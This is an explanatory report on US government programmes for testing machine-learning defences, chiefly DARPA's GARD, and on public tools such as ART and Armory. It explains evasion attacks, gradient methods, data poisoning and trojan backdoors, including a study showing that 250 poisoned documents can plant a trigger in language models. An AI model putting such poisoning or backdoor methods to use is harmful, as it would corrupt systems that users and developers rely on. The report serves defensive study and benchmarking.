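# Government programmes that test AI defences against attack: their design, their public tools and the problem of comparing defences

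## Attacks on machine-learning models and why governments test defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make machine-learning models misbehave and how developers can prevent it. An attacker may alter a model's inputs, its training data, or the model itself. Since 2019, United States government agencies have funded programmes that attack models under set conditions and score the defences that research teams submit. The main funders are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies (IARPA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

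Governments test defences because there is usually no way to prove them secure. The learning algorithms in wide use have no formal proofs of security, unlike many algorithms used in modern cryptography, as NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks. Developers adopt many protections simply because they appear to work.

### Evasion, data poisoning and trojans

An evasion attack changes a model's input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong answer, without tampering with the model itself. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did this to a stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers that looks like graffiti, stuck it on a real sign, photographed the sign from set distances and angles, and then filmed it from a moving car. Their image classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45"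 in all of the stills and in 84.8% of the video frames. To find one fixed pattern that works from many viewpoints, they optimised it over photographs taken under varying conditions, with artificial crops and brightness changes added. They had full knowledge of the classifier, which only labels a sign that some other component has already cut out of the picture. A detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, is harder to fool, though later attacks have managed it.

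Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST describes an early case from 2008 in which Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on such messages learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. This damage is fairly easy to notice because the filter's overall accuracy falls.

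A trojan, or backdoor, is much harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger, is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted one by poisoning a training set with copies of stop-sign images, each with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign and the label "speed limit". The resulting network misread 90.3% of stop signs that carried the square. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images, so a buyer who checked it on clean images would have had no reason to reject it. When Gu and colleagues put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

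The stickers and the Post-it cause the same misreading, but testing for them poses different problems. Eykholt and colleagues had to search for a pattern that would fool an untampered network, and a tester can run the same search. Gu and colleagues controlled the training, so they could choose any pattern. A tester who does not know that pattern has to find it or find traces of it in the model.

Language models have the same weakness. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to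 poison a fixed share of the data, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew. Producing gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker, but the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trojan that made a model switch from English to German.

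### What the attacker knows and may change

Any claim that a defence works needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they want to achieve. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs; NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A transfer attack requires neither full knowledge of the target model nor queries to it. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of that model to create adversarial inputs, and then tries them on the target. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that a network misclassified 40.9% of the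 images altered to fool a differently trained network.

Few real attackers have white-box access. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues in which attackers evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Testers still use white-box attacks because they want to measure the worst case, and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

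Tests must also limit what the attacker may change, since an attacker who can replace the whole image can always win. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written as epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm, or way of measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to each pixel separately. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, caps the combined size of all the changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels. On the 0 to 255 brightness scale common in digital images, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets every pixel change by about 3% of the range. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

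Physical attacks have different limits. An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign cannot alter the digital image inside the car, and cannot rely on the camera to pick up a change of 3%. But the stickers can be as bold as the attacker likes, as long as they stay on the sign and look like ordinary vandalism.

### Finding the worst change

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters θ to reduce the loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one. An evasion attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss larger. For an input *x* with correct answer *y*, and a change δ within the budget, the attacker's problem is

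$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

With white-box access the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a very cheap attack that uses only the signs of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

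The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

A toy classifier with four pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows how the attack works. The classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights 2, −3, 1 and −1, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. An image of a stop sign has pixel values 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Its score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.5, which the logistic formula turns into a 62% probability of "stop sign" and a loss of 0.47. The gradient of that loss is about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38, 0.38). With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third pixels by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1, which gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The score is now 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2. The probability drops to 45%, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier no longer answers "stop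 sign".

The score fell by 0.7, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes (0.1 × 7). That sum grows with the number of pixels. With 100 pixels of the same average weight, the same fall takes a change of only 0.004 per pixel, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and photographs have many thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such attacks exist mainly because many tiny changes, all pushing the same way, add up to a large one. Their best-known picture, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too small to see.

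In the toy classifier one step gives the best possible attack, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

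Here α is the step size, *S* is the set of allowed changes, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a pixel that moves the same way three times would be 0.12 from its original value, so the projection reduces that distance to 0.1. The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget and may restart from several.

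*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes restarting projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly all alike, and the researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This result is good evidence for using PGD as a standard test, though it does not rule out rare inputs with much higher loss that PGD misses.

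### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker alters each one within the threat model. In practice testers measure it with some particular attack, and the choice matters a good deal. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, several times with the same budget of 8:

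| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer, PGD with 7 steps on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| White-box, FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box, PGD with 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, PGD with 20 steps | 45.8% |

This network's true white-box robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, and a better attack might show that it is lower. Every measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper limit on the true value.

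That network was already a defended one. Mądry and colleagues had used adversarial training, the standard defence, in which the developer attacks the training inputs and trains the model to give the correct answers to the altered versions. In symbols, the attacker's maximum sits inside the developer's minimum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

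Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a network on FGSM examples of handwritten digits, which cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they also used FGSM to test it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness against PGD, because the networks had fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces. Training on PGD examples did produce robustness to PGD, but the developer has to run a multi-step attack throughout training, and accuracy on clean photographs fell to 87.3%, from the 95.2% that the same design reaches with ordinary training.

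The larger limit is that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. The digit-reading network from the same work, trained with a budget of 0.3, stayed accurate against changes up to that size, but its accuracy fell sharply soon beyond it. Mądry and colleagues found that it also kept good accuracy under $\ell_2$ changes, so some protection can carry over, but they again measured this with PGD, and other attacks might produce a different result. The training does not cover large changes to a small part of the image, such as a bold sticker.

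In 2025, NIST still listed adversarial training as one of three approaches that have proved resilient. The others are randomised smoothing, which takes a model's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input and can guarantee that this answer stays the same under small $\ell_2$ changes, and formal verification, which proves properties of a network but scales poorly. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation, and NIST says that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate is an open problem.

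### From single papers to common tests

In the papers described so far, the people who proposed a method also chose the data, trained the models and ran the attacks. Eykholt and colleagues designed their own road test because no standard one existed. Such results are hard to compare and sometimes hard to believe. Mądry and colleagues point to a defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban with a reported accuracy of 70% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, which no classifier could label. The reported accuracy was high because the defence was tested only against FGSM, a weak attack, but a reader who saw only that figure would have ranked the defence very high.

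A benchmarking programme can remove much of this trouble by having an evaluator who built none of the defences test them all on the same data and against the same attacks. An outside evaluator matters because authors have little reason to look hard for attacks that break their own defences.

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which announced a new programme, similarly described existing defences as built for specific, pre-defined attacks and vulnerable to any others. It also said that a self-driving car's software had mistaken an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The details suggest that this refers to work by Eykholt and colleagues. If so, the announcement overstates their result, because they fooled classifiers they had built themselves, using footage shot from a car that was not driving itself.

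DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed six days later and was gloomier. It described an arms race in which each new defence prompted an attack that got round it, and a field that "now appears increasingly pessimistic". There was evidence for this pessimism, as Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, largely with adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for each defence. DARPA called adversarial training promising because it works against any attack algorithm that stays within the chosen kind of change, but objected that it was slow and protected only against changes "in a predetermined metric". It therefore excluded research aimed solely at specific attacks. It also barred any organisation that won a contract to build defences from building the testbed.

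DARPA announced GARD in February 2019 and planned to run it for 48 months. The programme funded general defences against evasion and poisoning, and a common testbed to try them on. IARPA's TrojAI, which was still new when the trade news outlet MeriTalk reported on it in early 2019, deals with trojans hidden in AI models. In July 2024 NIST announced the public release of Dioptra, free software that developers and buyers can use to measure how attacks affect a model. DARPA began SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to build a team that attacks AI-equipped military systems the way an opponent would.

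## How DARPA's GARD programme was designed

When DARPA invited proposals for GARD in February 2019, it set three objectives: a theory of why attackers can deceive machine-learning models, defences that hold against whole classes of attack, and a method of testing that would show "which defense is most effective in a particular situation, given available resources". The third objective allows for the best defence to vary with the situation. For example, one defence might suit a camera that has to react within milliseconds, and another a server that can spend a minute on each image.

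### Who did what

DARPA split the work into technical areas (TAs). Teams in TA1.1 worked on theory, and teams in TA1.2 built defences. A single team, TA2, built the testbed, the software for testing all the defences against the same attacks. A separate Government Evaluator devised the test scenarios and ran the evaluations. DARPA expected to award several contracts for TA1 and one for TA2, and did not open the evaluator's role to bids.

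The theory teams could study what makes a model vulnerable, devise measures of robustness, or work out how much computing time, memory and energy a defence uses and how much protection it gives in return. DARPA asked them for defences with mathematical bounds on performance, stated in terms of the threat and the resources available. It judged these teams largely by their papers, some of which had to address the programme's own test scenarios.

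DARPA called TA1.2 the heart of the programme. Every TA1.2 team had to defend both models that process still images and models that process audio or video. Teams could choose to defend against evasion, data poisoning or both, and they had to identify the point at which their defence fails. Their scores depended on the variety of attacks and scenarios a defence withstood and how well it performed against each. DARPA suggested drawing ideas from biology, such as the immune system, but gave no credit for biological realism in itself.

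The TA2 team had to write working code for the attacks, the baseline defences and the measurements. The government chose the attack suite at the start and revised it before evaluations.

An organisation could bid for both TA1 and TA2, but if DARPA chose it for TA1, it could hold no part of TA2. DARPA said that it wanted objective test results, and a team with both jobs could bias them even without being dishonest. The testbed builder writes the attacks, and a small mistake can make an attack much too weak. For example, if PGD starts from the original image and takes seven steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.1, no pixel can move by more than 0.07, so the attack never uses the whole budget. Every defence then looks stronger than it is, and a team whose own defence is being tested has little reason to look for the error. The testbed builder also writes the baseline defence, and a badly trained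 baseline makes the defences compared with it look better. TA2 was also in regular contact with the evaluator about the details of attacks and scenarios, so a team with both jobs would have known more about the test than its rivals did.

A general DARPA policy added a second barrier, since a firm that advised or supported any DARPA office could not be a performer at the same time. However, DARPA invited all performers to join the discussion of scenarios and promised them ample notice before each evaluation, so the defence teams knew what the tests would cover and could comment on it beforehand.

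### What a scenario fixed

Each evaluation scenario had its own threat model and its own limits on what the attacker and the defender could do. Under DARPA's design, the attack could be evasion or data poisoning, could be white-box, black-box or transfer, and could alter either a digital file or the physical scene. The model might have to classify an object, find it in a picture, or predict what comes next. Scenarios could also limit each side's time and computing power, which DARPA thought earlier work on attacks had often treated as unlimited. Each scenario also set priorities, for example by penalising some kinds of error more heavily than others.

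DARPA specified that the first audio tests would include telling apart 20 speakers with the same accent and language. In a hypothetical scenario based on that task, the attacker might be allowed to add a faint sound to each recording, up to a stated loudness, without any access to the model. The defence would have to answer in real time, and accepting the wrong speaker would count as a worse error than rejecting the right one. Changing one of these conditions could easily reverse the ranking of two defences. For example, a defence that runs each recording through ten models and takes a vote might rank first with unlimited time but be too slow to use during a phone call.

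DARPA required at least one scenario in each phase to take place in the physical world. The rest could be digital, or could use simulations to prepare for physical tests. DARPA considered physical attacks important because they bypass any defence that protects only the data already inside a system. For example, checking that nobody has altered an image file doesn't help against a sticker on a street sign, because the file is an unaltered picture of the sticker. Physical tests are slow and hard to repeat exactly, because the light, angle and distance keep changing, which is probably why DARPA required only one per phase.

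DARPA thought that researchers could learn little about defences for large models from the simple images used in much of the earlier work, so it asked for datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

### Three phases of increasing difficulty

DARPA divided the 48-month programme into three phases and told bidders to assume a start date of 1 December 2019. Each phase had a main evaluation towards its end and less formal ones before it.

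| Phase | Months | Inputs to the defended model | What the phase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | One sensor: still images, a single audio source or a single camera | Classifying and locating objects; evasion or poisoning |
| 2 | 13–30 | Several sensors, such as multiple cameras or audio sources | Prediction; black-box attacks; combined attacks; trojans; stricter limits on missed detections |
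| 3 | 31–48 | Several modalities, such as video with audio | White-box attacks; defences that gather data actively and adapt; stricter limits on targeted errors |

Extra sensors should help the defender, because the attacker has to fool all of them consistently. A printed sticker may change a camera's image without changing the distances that a depth sensor measures. In the third phase, the defended system could also respond to a suspected attack, for instance by moving its camera for another look. Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers that fooled their classifier from many distances and angles, so moving the camera would not always be enough.

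The order in which GARD's attacks grew stronger affects how to interpret its results. DARPA listed black-box attacks as an added difficulty in phase 2 and white-box attacks in phase 3, which suggests that phase 1 would rely mainly on transfer attacks. But elsewhere in the same document, DARPA named all three types as possible test conditions without tying them to a phase, so the evaluator may have used white-box attacks before phase 3.

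If the evaluator kept to that order, an unchanged defence would probably have scored worse in phase 3 than in phase 1. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues tested did much worse under a white-box attack than under a transfer attack with the same budget. A team could therefore improve its defence between phases and still see its score stay level or fall. DARPA also raised its numerical goals in each phase, which made them harder still to meet.

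### Published attacks only

GARD relied "exclusively on published attacks", both for developing defences and for testing them. Performers could not invent new attacks to advance their research. TA2 had to add attacks to the suite as other researchers published them during the four years, so a defence designed in 2020 might be tested against an attack from 2022.

TA2 could also adapt a published attack to a scenario, for example by making a digital attack work in the physical world or under black-box conditions, and it could combine attacks. The programme needed this freedom because the published research had gaps. DARPA wrote in 2019 that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems. It also wrote that nobody had yet introduced attacks on systems that combine several kinds of sensor, and it planned to test such systems in phase 3. If there were too few published attacks for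 a team's research, the government would negotiate changes to that team's contracted work.

The reasons for the rule have to be inferred, but several practical ones seem likely. DARPA believed that attacks were already well ahead of defences, and a team free to invent attacks might have spent its money doing so, since a new attack is usually easier to produce than a defence that lasts. The rule also gives every team the same material to prepare from. If teams could bring their own attacks, each would be tempted to choose one that its own defence resisted. Published attacks also make a test easier for outsiders to repeat, and DARPA wanted a testbed that other organisations could use.

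A general reluctance to fund attack research is a less likely reason. Peraton Labs' *ARTS Lightning Talk 10* lists the company's work on theory and defences for GARD alongside another DARPA project, Techniques for Machine Vision Disruption, which aimed to disrupt computer vision with imperceptible noise. DARPA was apparently willing to fund new attacks, but not within GARD.

The drawback of the rule is that real attackers do not have to wait for a paper to be published. They can also use adaptive attacks. TA2 could adapt an attack to a scenario, but that is not the same thing.

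### What DARPA left out

GARD dealt only with attacks that make a model behave wrongly, so DARPA excluded attacks that steal data or reconstruct private information from a model. DARPA also left ordinary cybersecurity to other programmes, even when the system under attack used machine learning.

It also excluded robustness to random noise, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that chance would almost never produce. If noise nudges each of 100 pixels up or down at random, the probability that every nudge goes the way an attacker would choose is about one in $10^{30}$. FGSM finds that combination in one step. A model can therefore handle noisy images very well and still have no protection against an attacker.

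DARPA also excluded methods that only detect attacks, although it welcomed detection as one part of a defence. A system that detects an attack early can, for instance, stop accepting further input. But detection alone is not enough for a self-driving car, which still has to decide whether to stop when it detects something odd about a road sign.

The most consequential exclusion was of military systems and data. DARPA ran GARD as basic research, and its scenarios were not to imitate any particular system the armed forces used. This made openness much easier. DARPA expected to place no restrictions on publishing the basic research, and it allowed foreign organisations to take part if they met security and export rules. But a good result in GARD is only weak evidence that a defence would protect, say, a military drone. Tests can also overstate the threat from attacks. DARPA warned in *Securing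 Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that most attacks had worked mainly in controlled settings and might do less damage in the field.

### The contractors

Hava Siegelmann managed GARD at its launch, and Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, had taken over by December 2021. Draper said in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview from after ChatGPT's release, that GARD had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work and developed most of the algorithms. Three organisations did most of the testing and evaluation: IBM, the security company Two Six Technologies, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the United States government.

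DARPA (2021) named the same three, along with the University of Chicago and Google Research, as the makers of GARD's public resources. These include the Armory testbed, the ART library of attacks and defences (which IBM helped to develop) and APRICOT, a dataset for testing adversarial patches. DARPA credited MITRE with datasets and scenarios. In the original plan the Government Evaluator devised the scenarios, so MITRE may well have held that role. DARPA did not say so in the announcement, or name the company that held the TA2 contract.

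Google researchers wrote the tutorials on defending models and evaluating defences, and they also worked with GARD's teams on new defensive algorithms, according to Matt Turek, the deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD. This suggests that the people who built defences sometimes worked with those who taught others how to test them. It need not have broken the conflict-of-interest rule, which concerned who could hold the TA2 contract.

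Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the defence teams. Intel was the prime contractor and described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. In the first phase they worked on detecting objects in still images and video using spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Intel did not explain these terms in its announcement, but the idea is probably that real objects behave consistently. For example, a bus does not turn into a bird for one frame of a video, and it usually appears on the road rather than above it. To fool a detector that checks for this consistency, an attacker has to produce a consistent false scene, which should be harder than producing a single false label.

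### How the programme ended

GARD wound down in fiscal year 2024, roughly on schedule. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported from budget documents that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme that year and nothing for fiscal 2025. By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed the use of AI across the armed forces. Turek said that the military could now customise them for its own needs. Because GARD had avoided military data, this would mean testing the defences again on the systems they were meant to protect.

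It is much less clear how well the defences worked. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. He gave no scores, and even the best available defence can fail often. By the last phase, DARPA wanted defences to recover more than 95% of the accuracy lost to an attack. A limited search found no published results measured against DARPA's goals, and its *GARD* web page lists tools and contractors but no scores.

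Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could devise a single defence that would be perfect forever. He hoped instead that developers would adopt shared tools through which each new defence could spread quickly. This view is consistent with the 95% goal, because a defence could reach that level against the attacks published so far and then fail against the next one. For the same reason, even a full set of final scores would have begun to go out of date as soon as the testing stopped. DARPA should have those scores, because the TA2 contract required the team to deliver its test results. Outsiders have the software and can rerun the tests with newer attacks.

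## Public software and data for testing attacks and defences

To rerun GARD's tests, an outside researcher needs attacks, data, and software that runs the attacks under fixed conditions. Among GARD's public resources, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) provides the attacks, APRICOT provides some of the data, and Armory runs the tests. NIST separately developed Dioptra, which runs similar experiments and keeps a full record of them.

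### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM started ART outside GARD and has since donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI body. According to DARPA, ART began as a way for academics to share code, and GARD's researchers then worked to develop it further and add datasets and evaluation methods.

ART sorts attacks into four families: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. GARD tested the first two. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* defines extraction as stealing a model through queries. The attacker typically records the model's answers and trains a copy on them. Inference attacks target the privacy of the training data, for example by working out whether a particular patient's record was in it.

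Some of the defences clean up an input before it reaches the model, and others alter the model's output afterwards. Some, such as adversarial training, change how the developer trains the model. Others convert a finished model into a hardened one, or are designed to detect attacked inputs or poisoned training data. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox website listed 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules in 2024. AppSec Santa, a site about security software, lists more than 55 attacks and 30 defences and mentions a version from July 2025, though the site may count variants separately.

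Developers write models in many frameworks, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn, and an attack written for one would not normally run on another. ART solves this by wrapping each model in an object called an estimator, which has the same functions whatever framework the model uses. One function takes inputs and returns predictions, which is all a black-box attack needs. Another returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which PGD needs at every step. If the user can only query a model, for example through a web service, the estimator has only the first function and white-box attacks won't run on it.

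HEART, a selection of ART's tools that IBM prepared for United States military testers, includes example code that shows how to wrap a model. In HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a fictional tester called Amelia checks a detector that finds people and vehicles in pictures taken by drones. To wrap the detector, she specifies the size of the pictures (800 by 800 pixels, with three colour channels), the range of pixel values (0 to 1) and how the model rescales them. She also names the parts of the loss that the attack should increase, so that it targets errors about both what an object is and where it is.

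Amelia then runs PGD with a budget of 0.03, which is about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Under attack, the detector's mean average precision is 0.085. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the right objects with few false alarms. When she adds JPEG compression at quality 25 out of 100 to the wrapper as a defence, the score rises to 0.274. Compression discards fine detail, which makes up much of the attacker's change.

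The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. Amelia's code uses a single step of 0.01 and no random start, so no pixel can move by more than a third of the budget. The tutorial acknowledges that she should ideally attack the detector and the compression together, but gradients do not pass back through the compression code, so she computes the attack on the detector alone. The 0.274 is therefore a score against an attacker who takes one small step and does not know about the compression. The reference answers also appear to be the detector's own confident detections on the clean pictures. If so, the score measures how much the attack changed the detector's answers, which is not quite the same as how accurate they were.

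Next, Amelia tries a patch attack, which makes a strong change within a small circle. The tutorial calls this an adaptive attack because she chose it knowing that compression removes faint changes. But she does not redesign it for the defence, and she again computes it on the detector without compression. She judges the result by eye, and the printed code never runs the defended detector on the patched picture, so the tutorial gives no score for how well compression works against patches.

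ART cannot check whether an attack is a fair test of a defence. It runs the attack with whatever settings the user chooses, so a weak attack gives the defence a high score without any warning. Running attacks properly takes practice, so Google Research published a set of "test dummies" through GARD. These are defences built on common ideas and known to be broken, and researchers can practise by working out why they fail.

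### How Armory runs an evaluation

ART leaves the user to choose the attack, its settings and the data. Armory fixes these choices in a configuration file, so that two defences can be given the same test. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of Pentagon slides, names Two Six Technologies as Armory's developer. Armory's documentation acknowledges a DARPA contract, so the company probably held GARD's contract to build the testbed.

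One of the standard tests uses RESISC-45, a set of aerial and satellite pictures in 45 classes. Each class has 700 pictures, with 500 for training, 100 for checking progress during training, and 100 for the final test. The test's configuration file specifies this dataset and a model, DenseNet-121, that the developers trained first on ImageNet and then on RESISC-45. It also specifies the defence (JPEG compression), the attack and its settings, and the measurement (accuracy).

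The user starts the evaluation with the command `armory run`, followed by the file's name. Armory launches a Docker container, a sealed package that holds a program and the exact versions of the other software it needs. Inside the container, Armory loads the data and model, applies the defence and measures accuracy on clean pictures. It then makes the attacked pictures, measures accuracy on those, saves the scores to a results folder and removes the container. Armory's developers wrote every attack and defence to ART's standard form, so a user can swap one for another by editing the file.

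An earlier edition of Armory's *Scenarios* has these results for the RESISC-45 test:

| Pictures | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 92% |
| Perturbation attack | 6% | 40% |
| Patch attack | 23% | 21% |

Compression lowered accuracy on clean pictures by one point and raised it by 34 points under the perturbation attack. Under the patch attack, accuracy was slightly lower with compression than with no defence. Armory's developers called the test "grey-box" because they made the attacked pictures using the undefended model and then showed them to the defended one. As in Amelia's test, the attacker knew the model but not the defence, so 40% is only an upper limit on the defended model's robust accuracy.

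Armory has many other tests of this kind. The main ones in Armory's *Scenarios* are:

| Task | Data | Attacks | Baseline defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech recordings | PGD, an inaudible-noise attack, Kenansville | MP3 compression |
| Identifying speakers | LibriSpeech recordings | White-box, black-box and adaptive evasion | None listed |
| Classifying images | RESISC-45, CIFAR-10, handwritten digits | White-box, black-box and adaptive evasion | JPEG compression |
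| Classifying land from radar and optical images | So2Sat | A patch in one sensor's data | JPEG compression |
| Detecting objects | xView overhead images, APRICOT, DAPRICOT | Patches | JPEG compression |
| Detecting objects with colour and depth | Scenes from the CARLA driving simulator | Patches | JPEG compression |
| Tracking pedestrians | CARLA videos | Patches | Video or JPEG compression |
| Recognising actions in video | UCF101 | Patches, flicker, altered frames or borders | Video compression |
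| Resisting poisoned training data | Road signs, spoken commands, small photographs | Several kinds of poisoning | Filters and others |

Every baseline defence against evasion in this table is a form of compression. HEART's *How to Create Defenses* calls adversarial training the gold standard, so beating only Armory's baseline would be weak evidence that a team's defence is strong.

In some scenarios, the attacker has a more realistic goal than causing a wrong label. In speech recognition, for example, an attacker may try to make the transcript contradict what the speaker said by changing very few words. Turning "do not stop" into "do stop" would count as a small error by the usual measure, the share of words transcribed wrongly, so Armory also measures whether the new sentence follows from the original or contradicts it.

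The poisoning scenarios differ mainly in what the attacker does to the labels. Gu and colleagues' attack on stop signs was a dirty-label attack, because they gave every poisoned image the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger and faint changes that resemble the target class but keeps the labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. In an attack called Witches' Brew, the attacker uses no trigger and tries to make the model misread a few test pictures chosen beforehand. Two of the baselines are a random filter, which removes training examples at random, and a perfect filter, which removes exactly the poisoned ones. A team can use them to see where its defence falls between guessing and complete success.

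### What Armory's published results show

Armory's developers published baseline results for many of these scenarios. *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* covers 100 overhead pictures, two attacks and three sizes of patch. JPEG compression lowered the detector's mean average precision on clean pictures from 0.284 to 0.232. It also lowered the score in four of the six attacked conditions and raised it slightly in the other two, from 0.071 to 0.094 and from 0.076 to 0.092. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, since without a defence the largest patch did slightly less damage than the middle-sized one.

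A second sensor does not in itself protect a model from attack. In Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*, which used radar and optical images, accuracy fell from 58.3% to zero when the attacker altered only one sensor's data, in a patch covering 5% of the image. This happened whichever sensor the attacker chose, and whether or not compression was on. The baseline model merges the two streams into a single answer, and its described design has no step that checks whether they disagree.

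In one test on simulated street scenes, Armory's developers could not run the patch attack against the defended model because their JPEG code did not let gradients through, so they reported no result. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* also has a gap where an attack and a defence were incompatible. These gaps matter when comparing defences, because a defence has not withstood the standard attack if that attack can't run against it. A careless tester could instead have run an attack that silently failed and recorded a high score for the defence.

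Armory also leaves out many real-world physical conditions. Its speaker-identification scenario assumes that the altered sound reaches the model without echo, background noise or loudspeaker distortion. Its patch tests on simulated scenes are more realistic, although software still draws the patch.

### From a container to a library

GARD's teams used the container version of Armory, which had reached version 0.19.0 "for Eval 8" by the last stage of the programme, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. The developers then reworked it into a package called armory-library, and the old version's description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, directs anyone outside GARD to it.

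Users call the library from their own Python programs. They supply a model and a dataset, and take an attack from the library or from ART, as Two Six Labs' *Getting Started* explains. An evaluation consists of "chains", each of which specifies a dataset, any changes to the data, a model, the measurements to take, and any samples or predictions to save. For the RESISC-45 test, a user might define one chain with clean pictures and one with attacked pictures, then two more for the defended model. The chains run independently but can share parts, so a user can define a model once and reuse it.

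The change makes it easier to test a new model, because the user no longer has to fit it into Armory's container. But the container also fixed the version of every piece of software in the test. Scores can shift slightly if a new version of an image library resizes pictures a little differently, so someone who wants to reproduce GARD's results is probably better off with the old testbed.

### APRICOT's photographs of printed patches

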